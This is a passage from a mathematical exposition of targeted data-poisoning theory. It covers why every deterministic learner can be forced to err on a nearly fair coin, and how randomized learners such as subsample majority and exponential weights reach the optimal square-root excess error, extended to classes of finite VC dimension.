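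How many points that covers depends on the class and the distribution. For linear classifiers in nine dimensions, with points uniform in a ball, the learner can certify over 80 percent of points when 1 percent of a large sample is poisoned. In other cases it can certify almost nothing. One example has 10,000 equally likely points and a class containing the rule that always answers 0 and every rule that answers 1 at exactly one point. If the target always answers 0, n is 100,000 and η is 0.0001, changing the target's answer at one point affects only about 10 training examples. This is fewer than 2ηn = 20, so the adversary can block the certificate at almost any point it chooses. Even without certificates, partition and vote has an error of at most 0.42 percent on this class, because the class has VC dimension 1.

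The guarantee is weaker in the agnostic setting, where a certified prediction can be wrong, but only when every low-error rule is wrong too. For a coin with p = 0.6 and a small budget, "always heads" is the only low-error rule, and a certified prediction of heads is wrong 40 percent of the time.

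## Why every deterministic learner fails on the coin

Majority vote fails on nearly fair coins because an adversary who knows the target can reverse a close vote. Setting a different threshold, giving some tosses more weight, or looking for patterns in their order would not protect a deterministic learner. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner, there is a coin on which the adversary can force an error close to 1 by altering about √(n ln 2n) of the n tosses. For a million tosses, that is about 3,800, or 0.38 percent.

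### A coin that splits the predictions evenly

Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p. Some learners fail without any poisoning. If a learner predicts heads on a sample of all tails, the adversary picks p = 0. The target is then always tails, so the learner loses every game although OPT is 0. A learner that predicts tails on a sample of all heads fails in the same way at p = 1.

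Every other learner has α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. Because the learner is deterministic, it predicts heads on a fixed set of samples. A particular sample with k heads occurs with probability

p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

and α(p) is the sum of these probabilities over the set. It is therefore a polynomial in p, which means it has no jumps, and it must equal 1/2 at some bias q between 0 and 1.

For a majority vote over three tosses, α(p) = 3p² − 2p³ and q = 1/2. For a learner that predicts heads only when all three tosses are heads, α(p) = p³ and q is about 0.794. The argument works for any set of samples, so it doesn't matter how complicated the rule is or how much computing power it needs.

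### Nearly every sample is close to both predictions

On a coin with bias q, the learner predicts heads on half of all samples, weighted by probability. For any sample, let D be the smallest number of tosses the adversary must alter to make the learner predict heads. D is 0 for the half that already lead to heads, and the remaining step is to show that it is small for nearly all the others.

This follows from concentration of measure. A quantity that depends on many independent tosses, and changes little when any one of them changes, is almost always close to its average. Altering one toss changes D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard concentration result, then implies that the probability that D is at least t below its average is at most e^(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for the probability that D is at least t above its average.

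Let a be the average of D. D is a full a below its average when it equals 0, which happens half the time. So 1/2 is at most e^(−2a²/n), and therefore

a ≤ √(n ln 2 / 2).

For a million tosses, the average of D is at most 589. The probability that D exceeds its average by √(n ln n / 2), or 2,628, is at most one in a million. Altering 3,217 tosses is therefore enough to make the learner predict heads on all but one sample in a million, and the same argument works for tails.

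Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody bounded the average in this way in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). Hanneke and colleagues instead used an inequality that Talagrand published in 1995. If half of all samples have some property, the probability that a sample is more than b changes away from every sample with that property is at most 2e^(−b²/n). Setting b = √(n ln 2n) makes this bound 1/n. For a million tosses, b is 3,809, slightly more than the direct calculation requires.

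The adversary picks p = q, looks at the target and alters the sample so that the learner predicts the opposite. The learner's error is then at least 1 − 1/n, while OPT is at most 1/2.

The next table compares this general bound with the number of changes that defeats majority vote on a fair coin. Both numbers are for an attack that succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n.

| Training tosses | Changes that defeat any deterministic learner | As a share of the sample | Changes that defeat majority vote |
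|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 315 | 3.1% | 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,800 | 0.38% | 2,400 |
| 100,000,000 | 44,000 | 0.044% | 28,000 |

The general bound on how many examples an adversary must corrupt is less than twice the number for majority vote, so no other deterministic rule could be much harder to attack. The share of the sample that must be corrupted also shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, so for any fixed η, however small, every deterministic learner fails once it has enough data.

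The proof shows that a suitable altered sample exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Against majority vote, the adversary can flip any tosses on the winning side. Against an arbitrary rule, the adversary might have to search through possible sets of tosses, and the number of ways to choose 3,809 tosses out of a million has more than 10,000 digits. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) that attacks of this kind can run in polynomial time.

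### Raising the excess error above one half

With a larger budget, the adversary can pick a coin with a lower OPT and make its tosses look like those of the coin q. Suppose q is at most 1/2 and the adversary can make η′n further changes. (If q is above 1/2, heads and tails swap roles.)

1. The adversary picks p = q − η′, or p = 0 if that is negative. OPT is then at most 1/2 − η′.
2. It turns each tail into a head with probability (q − p)/(1 − p), which disguises the coin in the same way as in the attack on majority vote.
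3. It looks at the target and makes up to √(n ln 2n) further changes to get the wrong prediction.

Step 2 takes at most η′n changes on average, and exceeds this by more than √(n ln n / 2) with probability at most 1/n. The whole attack therefore fails with probability at most 2/n, and the excess error is at least

1/2 + η′ − 2/n.

Suppose a learner with q = 1/2 has a million tosses and η′ is 0.05. The adversary picks p = 0.45 and needs about 50,000 changes to disguise the coin, up to 2,628 more to account for chance variation, and another 3,809 to control the prediction. The total is up to about 5.6 percent of the sample, and the excess error is about 0.55.

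The adversary makes random choices in step 2, but Hanneke and colleagues point out that it could fix the most damaging choices in advance and be at least as effective.

### At least twice OPT

Hanneke and colleagues also state the result for general hypothesis classes: for any class with at least two rules, a deterministic learner can be forced to an error of at least 2·OPT plus a term proportional to η′. To derive this from the coin, note that the error cannot exceed 1. If the excess error is at least 1/2 + η′, then OPT is at most 1/2 − η′, so 1/2 + η′ is at least OPT + 2η′. Adding OPT to the excess error gives

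error ≥ 2·OPT + 2η′,

apart from terms of order 1/n.

This is compatible with the agnostic guarantee for partition and vote, which bounds the error by a constant times OPT plus a term of order dη. That bound is weak for nearly fair coins, since even a constant of 2 would allow an error of 0.98 at OPT = 0.49. The coin rules out any constant below 2, including the constant of 1 that agnostic learning normally requires.

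For the coin, the best constant is 2, and majority vote achieves it on large samples. Majority vote's error exceeds OPT only when p is within η of one half, where 2·OPT + 2η is at least 1. Hanneke and colleagues left open the best constant for general classes.

### Possible escapes

Moving the threshold away from 0.5 increases the excess error. If the learner predicts heads when the fraction of heads is at least θ, then q is close to θ in a large sample. The attack at that coin gives an error near 1, while OPT is the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, so the excess error is about 0.5 for θ = 0.5 and about 0.9 for θ = 0.1. The theorem also covers a learner that adjusts its threshold after seeing the sample, because its prediction is still a fixed function of the tosses.

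A learner could instead get its randomness from the sample by using a hash function, which scrambles the tosses into a random-looking number u between 0 and 1. It would then predict heads if u is at most the fraction of heads. On clean data, this behaves like the randomized learner that draws u at random. But altering any single toss produces a new u. At p = 0.9, about one in ten such alterations leads to a prediction of tails, so the adversary needs to try only about ten to find one that works. It can force an error near 1 by altering one toss in a million, although OPT is 0.1. The theorem also covers this learner, which is far easier to attack than majority vote.

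The same idea does work against an oblivious adversary, because the tosses stay independent. The learner can read its first tosses in pairs, recording 0 for heads then tails, 1 for tails then heads, and nothing when the two match. Whatever the coin's bias, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the learner gets fair random bits. On a nearly fair coin, about 80 tosses yield 20 bits, enough for a good seed. An adversary who sees the sample can rewrite those 80 tosses and so choose the seed. Whether the adversary sees the sample therefore matters a great deal for deterministic learners. Blanc and Valiant's proof that the two adversaries are equivalent relies on random subsampling, which a deterministic learner cannot do.

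The learner could also compute its seed from the test point, which the adversary cannot corrupt. The conversions to deterministic rules by Blanc and by Klivans and colleagues rely on a distribution spread over many points, but the coin has only one. The seed is therefore the same number u in every game, so the learner is a threshold rule with θ = u and the theorem applies.

A learner that draws a random seed u in each game avoids this failure, even if the adversary can see the seed. Every value of u gives a threshold rule that fails on coins with p close to u, but as Chornomaz and colleagues explain, the adversary has to fix the distribution before the learner draws the seed. With η = 0.05, altering the sample can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one only if u falls within 0.05 of the fraction of heads, on the side that the adversary needs. This happens in about one game in twenty.

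The theorem does not cover a learner that outputs a probability either. If the learner outputs the fraction of heads, its average output at q = 1/2 is still 1/2, but with a million tosses nearly every sample gives an output within 0.002 of 1/2, instead of half the samples giving 0 and half giving 1. Changing 3,809 tosses moves the output by only 0.004. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that even when a learner is not deterministic, concentration of measure lets the adversary reach any output that clean samples produce reasonably often. For this learner, all of those outputs are close to 1/2. If the learner rounds its probability to a definite prediction, it becomes deterministic again and the attack works.

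### Coin-flipping protocols and p-tampering

Cryptographers had studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s. In a collective coin-flipping protocol, n parties who don't trust each other broadcast messages, and a fixed rule turns them into one shared random bit. If each party sends a single bit, the messages correspond to the training tosses, the rule to a deterministic learner, and a corrupted party to an altered toss.

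Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, trace the question to Ben-Or and Linial, who showed in 1985 that majority vote withstands about √n corrupted parties, ignoring logarithmic factors, and conjectured that no protocol does better. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved the conjecture in 1989 for protocols in which each party sends one bit. Tauman Kalai, Komargodski and Raz extended the proof to longer messages in 2018, and Haitner and Karidi-Heller extended it to any number of rounds.

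These attacks assume the adversary can choose which parties to corrupt while the protocol runs. If it must choose them in advance, some protocols withstand a constant fraction of corrupted parties. Even an adversary that can choose during the protocol may be able to push the result in only one direction. Suppose each party sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if nobody sends 0. If the adversary must corrupt a party before that party speaks, it cannot take back a 0 that an honest party has sent. Corrupting half the parties raises the probability of a 1 from about 0.37 to at most 0.61.

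Haitner and Karidi-Heller point out that a poisoning attack should be able to force either result. In the coin problem, the adversary needs heads in some games and tails in others, depending on the target. It can force either one because it sees every toss before altering any. Against the rule just described, it would find the few zeros in the sample and change them.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody are credited with first noticing that an attack on a coin-flipping protocol is also a data-poisoning attack. In 2017 they introduced p-tampering, an attack in which the adversary gains control of each training example independently with probability p. Here p is a corruption rate, not the bias of a coin. The adversary may replace the examples it controls, but only with correctly labelled ones.

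In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) gave a polynomial-time attack that raises the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 by at least p times its variance. The function can be the learner's loss on a chosen test example. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it estimates how each possible replacement would affect the final result if the remaining examples were clean. The technique grew out of attacks on randomness extractors, which are fixed functions meant to turn imperfect random bits into nearly fair ones.

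The adversary's guaranteed gain is small. If the learner is wrong half the time, the variance is 1/4, so controlling 1 percent of the examples raises the error by at least 0.0025. Some rules are hard to attack this way. For example, a learner that copies the first toss is safe in 99 percent of games because the adversary doesn't control that toss.

In 2018, the same three authors let the adversary choose which examples to replace after seeing the whole sample. The guarantee then becomes far stronger. If a deterministic learner errs on a test example with probability ε on clean data, the adversary can raise this to at least 1 − γ by replacing

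√(n ln(1/(εγ)))

examples. Raising the error from 1 to 99 percent takes about 3,000 replacements in a million. Setting ε = 1/2 and γ = 1/n gives √(n ln 2n), the number in the theorem on the coin.

This attack works only if the learner already makes the desired error with some probability on clean data. The formula implies that a prediction can withstand ηn changes only if that probability is below roughly e^(−η²n). In the realizable setting, partition and vote can meet this condition for most test points, because a majority of many accurate rules is extremely unlikely to be wrong. For a coin, the realizable setting allows only p = 0 and p = 1, so α(p) can go from 0 to 1 with no coin in between. Hanneke and colleagues contributed the proof that when every bias is allowed, each deterministic learner has a coin on which both predictions are common, so the adversary can force either one.

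## Random prediction and the square-root loss

A deterministic learner has to switch its prediction abruptly from tails to heads somewhere, and the adversary can pick a coin for which a few altered tosses determine its prediction. A learner that outputs a probability can make the change gradually. Hanneke and colleagues proved that deterministic learners fail but left open whether randomness would help. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that it does, and that the lowest excess error any learner can guarantee on one coin is of order √η. This error goes to zero with the corruption budget, but more slowly.

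### Why a square root

Against an adversary who does not know the target, the best learner predicts heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as f, the fraction of heads in the altered sample, goes from 1/2 − η to 1/2 + η. An adversary who knows the target can push f across that whole range. The learner can instead raise the probability over a wider range, from 0 at f = 1/2 − w to 1 at f = 1/2 + w, where w > η.

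If the sample is large enough, f is almost exactly p before the attack. The adversary can move f by η, which changes the probability of predicting heads by η/(2w). It lowers f when the target is heads and raises f when the target is tails, so the error increases by η/(2w) either way. This increase is smaller when the range is wider.

But a wide range also makes the learner hesitate on clean data. If p = 1/2 + γ, with γ between 0 and w, the learner predicts tails with probability 1/2 − γ/(2w), and each such prediction costs 2γ. The clean excess error is

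γ − γ²/w,

which is largest at γ = w/2, where it equals w/4. The excess error under attack is therefore at most

η/(2w) + w/4.

The first term falls as w grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at w = √(2η), where the terms are equal and add up to about 0.71√η. For η = 0.01, w is 0.14 and the excess error is 0.071. Reducing the budget by a factor of 100 would reduce the excess error only by a factor of 10.

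### The majority of a random subsample

Chornomaz and colleagues describe a learner that draws about 1/η tosses at random from the sample and predicts whichever side is more common among them. Its probability of predicting heads rises gradually with the share of heads in the sample, though the learner never computes that probability. The adversary does not know which tosses the learner will draw.

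With η = 0.01, let the subsample have 101 tosses, an odd number, so that there are no ties. The adversary has altered one toss in a hundred, so the subsample contains about one altered toss on average, and it contains at least one with probability 64 percent. That sounds bad for the learner, but an altered toss usually makes no difference. It changes the majority only if the other 100 tosses split 50–50. On a fair coin this happens with probability 0.0796, so the attack changes the prediction with probability of about

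1.01 × 0.0796 = 0.080.

The error on a fair coin rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Majority vote over the whole sample would have an error close to 1.

For a subsample of k tosses, an even split among the others has probability of about √(2/(πk)), and the expected number of altered tosses is kη. The attack on a fair coin therefore costs about

kη · √(2/(πk)) = η√(2k/π).

A random subsample of a clean sample is k uncorrupted tosses, so by Kontorovich and Pinelis's result on majority vote, the clean excess error is at most about 0.17/√k, or 0.017 for 101 tosses. With k = 1/η, the attack adds 0.80√η to the error and the clean excess is at most about 0.17√η, so both are of order √η.

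This result depends on the even-split calculation. Gao and colleagues analyzed random subsampling with a union bound, which counts every subsample containing an altered example as a failure. For the coin, that approach gives a loss of kη + 0.17/√k. The best k is then of order η^(−2/3), and the loss is of order η^(1/3). At η = 0.01, a subsample of three tosses would give a guaranteed excess error of about 0.12.

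### Exponential weights

The second learner gives each rule a weight that falls exponentially with its loss, meaning the fraction of the sample that the rule gets wrong. It then picks a rule with probability proportional to

e^(−t·loss),

where t controls how strongly the learner favors the better rule. "Always heads" has loss 1 − f and "always tails" has loss f, so the probability of predicting heads is

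e^(−t(1−f)) / (e^(−t(1−f)) + e^(−tf)) = 1/(1 + e^(−t(2f−1))).

With t = 0, the learner ignores the sample and guesses. As t grows, its prediction approaches the majority vote. Chornomaz and colleagues set t = √(ln 2/η), where the 2 is the number of rules. For η = 0.01, t is about 8.33.

On a fair coin, the adversary can lower f to 0.49, which makes the probability of heads 0.458, or raise it to 0.51, which makes it 0.542. The learner's error is 0.542 in both cases, so the attack raises the error by about 0.04.

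The general bound follows from the log-odds of predicting heads, which are t(2f − 1). The adversary can change them by at most 2tη. A probability never changes by more than a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so the attack raises the probability of a wrong prediction by at most tη/2.

On a clean coin with p = 1/2 + γ, the learner predicts tails with probability 1/(1 + e^(2tγ)), and the excess error is

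2γ/(1 + e^(2tγ)).

Its maximum over γ is about 0.28/t. For t = 8.33 this is 0.033, reached by a coin with p of about 0.58. As with the width w, increasing t makes the learner more accurate on clean data but easier to attack. Choosing t proportional to 1/√η keeps both the loss on clean data and the loss from an attack of order √η.

The following table shows the trade-off for η = 0.01 on a large sample. The last column gives the learner's largest excess error under the attack, taken over all coins. It can be less than the sum of the other two columns because their worst cases occur on different coins.

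| Learner | Cost of the attack on a fair coin | Largest clean excess | Largest excess under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one random toss | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Majority of 5 random tosses | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| Majority of 25 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Majority of 101 | 0.080 | 0.017 | 0.088 |
| Majority of 1,001 | 0.237 | 0.005 | 0.237 |
| Exponential weights, t = 8.33 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.066 |

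Compared with a majority of 101 tosses, exponential weights halve the damage from the attack but double the clean excess. A majority over a smaller subsample of 25 tosses performs almost identically to exponential weights, so the difference comes from how gradually each learner's prediction changes as the data change.

The resemblance is not a coincidence. Chornomaz and colleagues arrived at exponential weights by asking how often a subsample majority picks each rule. The answer is roughly in proportion to the exponential of minus the rule's squared loss, and they dropped the square to simplify the learner. On the coin, dropping it changes nothing, since

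f² − (1 − f)² = 2f − 1.

Exponential weights apply just as easily to classes with many rules, where training on a small subsample can be much less stable than a majority vote.

### What the proof guarantees

The formal guarantee uses the fact that the error under attack is at most the clean error plus the instability. For exponential weights over m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the instability is at most 4√(η ln m) and that the clean excess is at most

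√(η ln m) + 4√(ln(2m)/n).

The last term is the sampling error, which is also of order √η once n is at least 1/η. For the coin, m is 2, and with η = 0.01 and a large sample, the two bounds add up to about 0.42, while a direct calculation gives 0.066. The bound from the proof therefore has the correct square-root dependence on η, but its constant is about six times too large.

Part of the clean bound has a short proof that does not depend on where the data came from. The average of e^(t·loss) over the learner's random choice is m/W, where W is the sum of all the weights, because each rule's factor e^(t·loss) cancels its weight. W is at least the weight of the best rule, so this average is at most m·e^(t·(best loss)). Since the exponential is a convex function, e raised to t times the average loss is no larger than that. Taking logarithms gives

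average loss ≤ best loss + (ln m)/t.

Exponential weights were already familiar from online learning, where a learner predicts a sequence of outcomes one at a time, and from differential privacy, which studies how to compute something from a dataset without revealing much about any one person's record. The standard method for protecting privacy randomizes the output so that changing one record barely changes the output probabilities. A learner facing poisoning needs the same stability, but when the adversary changes ηn records instead of one.

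In fact, an earlier result on stable prediction already implies the √η rate for the coin, up to a logarithmic factor. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, called a learner s-stable if replacing any one example changes its probability of predicting 1 by at most s. They constructed an s-stable learner with excess error ε for every class of finite VC dimension. For a class of VC dimension 1, such as the coin's, it needs on the order of

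1/(sε) + 1/ε²

examples, leaving out logarithms. With a large sample of n examples, s can therefore be as small as about 1/(εn). Replacing ηn examples then changes the prediction's probability by at most ηn·s, or about η/ε. The excess error under attack is at most about ε + η/ε, and the best choice is ε = √η.

Dagan and Feldman remarked that stability offers some protection against targeted poisoning, but they were studying privacy and did not work out the rate. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound on the number of examples. That bound is proportional to d − 1, so it is zero for the coin, and proving that no learner can beat √η on a single coin takes a different argument.

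### The response curve

A learner on the coin could be any function from samples to probabilities, and with 100 tosses there are 2^100 possible samples. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this complexity by looking only at the learner's average behavior. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p. The graph of F(p) for p from 0 to 1 is the learner's response curve.

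| Learner | F(0.40) | F(0.45) | F(0.50) | F(0.55) | F(0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one random toss | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Exponential weights, t = 8.33 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Majority of 101 random tosses | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Majority of 10,001 tosses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a learner is accurate on clean data, its curve F must be low to the left of p = 1/2 and high to the right. At p = 1/2 + √η, the clean excess error is 2√η times the probability of predicting tails. If this excess is below √η/4, the learner predicts tails with probability less than 1/8, so F is above 7/8. Similarly, F must be below 1/8 at p = 1/2 − √η. The curve therefore rises by at least 3/4 over an interval of length 2√η.

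Dividing that interval into steps of width 2η gives about 1/√η steps, so the curve must rise by at least (3/4)√η over one of them. With η = 0.01, the curve climbs from below 1/8 at p = 0.4 to above 7/8 at p = 0.6. This interval contains ten steps of width 0.02, and the curve rises by at least 0.075 over one of them.

The adversary picks the coin p at the middle of that step. Suppose that it can change the coin's bias by η after seeing the target. If the target is heads, it lowers the bias to p − η, and the learner predicts heads with probability A = F(p − η). If the target is tails, it raises the bias to p + η, and the learner predicts heads with probability B = F(p + η). Write p = 1/2 + γ, with γ at least 0. (If γ is negative, heads and tails swap roles.) The excess error is

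p(1 − A) + (1 − p)B − (1 − p) = (B − A)/2 + γ(2 − A − B).

The last term can't be negative because A and B are probabilities. The adversary therefore gains at least half the rise of the step, which is (3/8)√η.

So every learner has an excess error of at least √η/4, either on clean data or under attack. At η = 0.01 this is 0.025. With exponential weights, for example, the curve rises by 0.083 between p = 0.49 and p = 0.51, and half of this rise, 0.042, is the error that the attack adds on a fair coin.

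### A list of coins that is hard for every learner

In that argument, the adversary needs to know the learner to find its steepest step. Chornomaz and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which the adversary draws the coin at random from a fixed list that the learner may know.

For η = 0.01, the list can consist of seven coins with biases 0.44, 0.46, and so on up to 0.56, and two end coins with biases 0.43 and 0.57. Half the time, the adversary draws one of the seven coins and shifts its bias by 0.01, down if the target is heads and up if it is tails. The other half of the time, it draws one of the end coins and leaves its bias unchanged.

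A sample that looks like tosses of a 0.45 coin could have come from the 0.44 coin with a target of tails or from the 0.46 coin with a target of heads, and the learner cannot tell which. The adversary's gain on each of the seven coins is at least half the rise of F across that coin's step, and the seven steps cover the range from 0.43 to 0.57 without gaps or overlaps. If D is the total rise F(0.57) − F(0.43), the average gain on the seven coins is therefore at least D/14. On the end coins the average excess error is 0.07(1 − D), because any shortfall of D below 1 adds to the learner's error there.

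Averaging the two halves gives

(D/14 + 0.07(1 − D))/2,

which is about 0.035 for every value of D. A learner with a steep curve loses on the seven coins, and one with a flat curve loses on the end coins. The best excess error at η = 0.01 is therefore between 0.035 and the 0.066 that exponential weights achieve. Against an adversary who does not know the target, the best possible excess error is 0.010.

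The fixed list becomes important when the learner faces many coins at once, since the adversary can then draw each bias independently.

### From an altered coin to an altered sample

The adversary in these arguments changes the coin before the tosses, so it is oblivious. In the actual game, the coin's bias stays at p and the adversary alters tosses after they land, so the lower bound has to carry over from the oblivious game to the actual one.

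The link is a coupling, a way of generating two random outcomes together so that they differ as rarely as possible. Two coins with biases p and p′ can share one number v, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with each coin landing heads if v is at most its bias. Each coin keeps its correct bias, and the two land differently only if v falls between p and p′, which happens with probability |p − p′|. Blanc and Valiant use couplings to define oblivious adversaries for every type of corruption. An adversary who sees the sample can also use the coupling. To imitate a coin with a lower bias, it turns each head into a tail with the right probability and leaves the tails alone, the same strategy that worked against majority vote.

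This changes ηn tosses on average when the biases differ by η, but the number varies and will exceed ηn about half the time. Chornomaz and colleagues deal with this by doubling the budget. The chance that the disguise needs more than 2ηn changes is at most e^(−ηn/3), so

error under an altered coin (budget η) ≤ error under an altered sample (budget 2η) + e^(−ηn/3).

Equivalently, an adversary with budget η can imitate an oblivious one with budget η/2. This reduces the lower bound by a factor of √2 and subtracts e^(−ηn/6). With η = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.19 at 1,000 tosses, which is larger than the bound, but less than one in ten million at 10,000 tosses.

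The final theorem guarantees an excess error of at least √η/36 when the number of tosses n is at least (6/η) ln(64/√η). For η = 0.01, this lower bound is only 0.0028 and applies from about 3,900 tosses. On smaller samples, the unavoidable error on clean tosses is already about this large.

For large samples, doubling the budget leaves far more margin than necessary. With a million tosses and a budget of 10,000 changes, the adversary can shift the coin by 0.0096. This takes 9,600 changes on average, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the adversary runs out of budget in fewer than one game in 10,000. The lower bound of 0.035 therefore holds almost unchanged in the actual game.

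This conversion works for every learner and needs no larger sample. The reverse conversion is harder, because a learner that resists an altered coin may fail on an altered sample. Exponential weights avoid this problem because they depend on the sample only through f, and an adversary who sees the tosses can change f by at most η.

### When the adversary sees the random bits

If its random choices are public, the subsample learner fails as badly as the learner that copies one random toss. Suppose the subsample learner announces which 101 of its 10,000 tosses it will use. The adversary may alter 100 tosses, and changing 51 of the announced ones is always enough to control the majority. Even at p = 1, where OPT is 0, the adversary can therefore make the learner lose every game.

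The repair that worked for the copying learner also works here. The repaired learner draws a single threshold r in advance, uniformly between 0 and 1, and predicts heads if r is at most the probability that the original learner would predict heads. In the subsample example, this probability is the share of all possible 101-toss subsamples with a majority of heads, so no small group of tosses matters more than the rest.

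To see why publishing r does no harm, fix the clean sample and suppose the target is heads. Let a be the lowest probability of heads the adversary can produce within its budget.

- If r is hidden, the adversary chooses a sample that gives a, and the learner loses with probability 1 − a.
- If r is public, the adversary can make the learner predict tails exactly when r is above a. This also has probability 1 − a.

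The same reasoning applies when the target is tails, with the highest probability in place of the lowest. The error is therefore the same in both cases, for every sample and every target.

With exponential weights on a fair coin and η = 0.01, the adversary can move the probability of heads between 0.458 and 0.542. If r is 0.2, the learner predicts heads whatever the adversary does, and if r is 0.8, it predicts tails. Only when r falls inside the interval can the adversary choose the prediction, and it then wins every time. Otherwise the prediction is fixed and wrong half the time. The total error is

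0.083 × 1 + 0.917 × 0.5 = 0.542,

the same as with hidden randomness.

The guarantee is an average over the threshold r, so it matters that the learner draws a new r for each game. If the learner draws r once and keeps it, r has about a one in twelve chance of landing in the interval, and then the learner loses every game on the fair coin.

### Why the coin must come first

Once r is public, the learner is a deterministic function of the sample. The theorem on deterministic learners would then apply, except that the adversary chooses p before the learner draws r.

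If the adversary may choose p after seeing r, this protection disappears. With exponential weights, the learner predicts heads when f is at least

θ = 1/2 + ln(r/(1 − r))/(2t).

The adversary picks the coin with p = θ. On a large sample, f lands very close to θ, so a few changes can move it to either side. The error is close to 1, while OPT is the smaller of θ and 1 − θ.

For η = 0.01, the results for three values of r are as follows.

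| Threshold r | Coin the adversary picks | OPT | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.632 |

If r is so close to 0 or 1 that θ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the learner always makes the same prediction, and the adversary picks a coin that always lands the other way. The excess error is thus about one half or more for every r and averages 0.58. The same learner keeps its excess error below 0.07 when the adversary must choose the coin first.

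## From one coin to general hypothesis classes

A class of VC dimension d shatters some set of d points, so its rules can label each of those points independently. If the labels are random, each point behaves like a separate coin. Chornomaz and colleagues used this to extend the coin result to every class of finite VC dimension. The lowest excess error a learner can guarantee under targeted poisoning is of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor.

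### The d-coin problem

The game now has d coins, each with its own unknown bias. Each example is generated by picking a coin uniformly at random and tossing it once, and consists of which coin it was and how it landed. The training sample consists of n such examples, and the target is one more. The adversary sees everything and alters at most ηn training examples. The learner then predicts the target toss, knowing which coin it comes from.

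With ten coins, 100,000 examples and η = 0.001, each coin appears about 10,000 times and the adversary may alter 100 examples. It knows which coin is the target, so it can make all 100 changes to that coin's tosses, corrupting 1 percent of them. With d coins, the adversary can corrupt a fraction dη of the target's tosses, so the one-coin loss of order √η becomes √(dη).

A learner can keep its loss to this order by treating each coin separately. Exponential weights do this automatically when the class contains all 2^d labellings of the coins. The weight of a labelling is then a product of one factor per coin, so the learner in effect picks each coin's label independently. For each coin, the usual setting t = √(ln(2^d)/η) is equivalent to the one-coin setting for a budget of dη. With ten coins and η = 0.001, the learner treats each coin as the one-coin learner with t = 8.33 does, and its excess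 error is at most 0.066 on a large sample.

### Why the adversary randomizes the biases

Showing that no learner can do better is harder, because the other coins may help the learner. If all ten coins had the same bias, for example, a learner could pool their tosses. Only 0.1 percent of the pooled tosses would be corrupted, instead of 1 percent, and the learner could keep its excess error to about 0.021.

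An adversary who knows the learner would avoid equal biases in that case, but other learners pose a subtler problem. The adversary attacks a coin by setting its bias where the learner's response curve is steep. With several coins, the curve for coin 1 can depend on the tosses of coin 2, and vice versa. Moving the bias of coin 2 to a steep part of its own curve may then flatten the curve for coin 1. The adversary must fix all the biases before anyone knows which coin will be the target, so it needs a single combination that makes the coins hard on average.

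Chornomaz and colleagues solve this by drawing every bias independently from a single distribution that is hard for all one-coin learners. The tosses of the other coins then carry no information about the target coin's bias. The learner can use them only as random bits, and the one-coin bound already covers learners that use random bits.

The proof turns a d-coin learner into a one-coin learner. For each coin, it averages the probability of predicting heads over the biases and tosses of all the other coins. The result depends only on that coin's bias, so it is an ordinary response curve. Averaging the d curves gives one curve F, and the learner's average excess error over all coins and biases equals that of a one-coin learner with the curve F. Randomizing the biases therefore shows that at least one fixed combination of biases gives an excess error at least as large as this average.

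### The hard distribution

The list of nine coins in the one-coin analysis is a special case of a general construction. Let the budget on the target coin be β = dη.

1. Choose an odd number k and place k coins in steps of 2β, centered on a bias of 1/2.
2. Add two end coins with biases 1/2 − g and 1/2 + g, where g = kβ.
3. Half the time, draw one of the k middle coins. Shift its bias by β after seeing the target, down for heads and up for tails.
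4. The other half of the time, draw one of the end coins and leave it alone.

Let D be the rise of the learner's curve F between the two end coins. As with the nine coins, the average loss is at least D/(2k), or βD/(2g), on the middle coins and g(1 − D) on the end coins. The overall loss is therefore at least

½ · [βD/(2g) + g(1 − D)].

The adversary wants the loss to be large whatever D is. At g = √(β/2), the two terms containing D cancel, and the loss is about 0.35√β for every learner. For β = 0.01, this g is 0.0707, which is close to the g = 0.07 of the seven middle coins and explains why they worked so well.

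Because g must be an odd multiple of β, the adversary usually cannot hit the ideal value exactly. Chornomaz and colleagues accept any g between √β/2 and √β and conclude that the loss is at least √β/4. Their last inequalities do not hold at the narrow end of this range. With β = 0.01, a narrow grid of five middle coins has g = 0.05. For a learner whose curve runs backwards, so that D = −1, the formula then gives exactly zero. (Such a learner does badly on these coins, but the formula leaves out the term that would show it.)

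Using the widest grid that fits fixes the argument. For β = 0.01, this grid has nine middle coins, from 0.42 to 0.58, and end coins at 0.41 and 0.59. The formula then guarantees a loss of at least 0.028, slightly above √β/4. The widest grid guarantees a loss of at least √β/4 when β is at most 0.04, and at least 0.18√β for β up to 1/16. Both bounds exceed the lemma's √β/16, so the lemma still holds.

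With a large sample, the seven-coin grid gives a lower bound of 0.035 for the ten coins, so the best achievable excess error is between 0.035 and 0.066. This is the same range as for one coin with a budget ten times larger.

### Why subsampling is not enough

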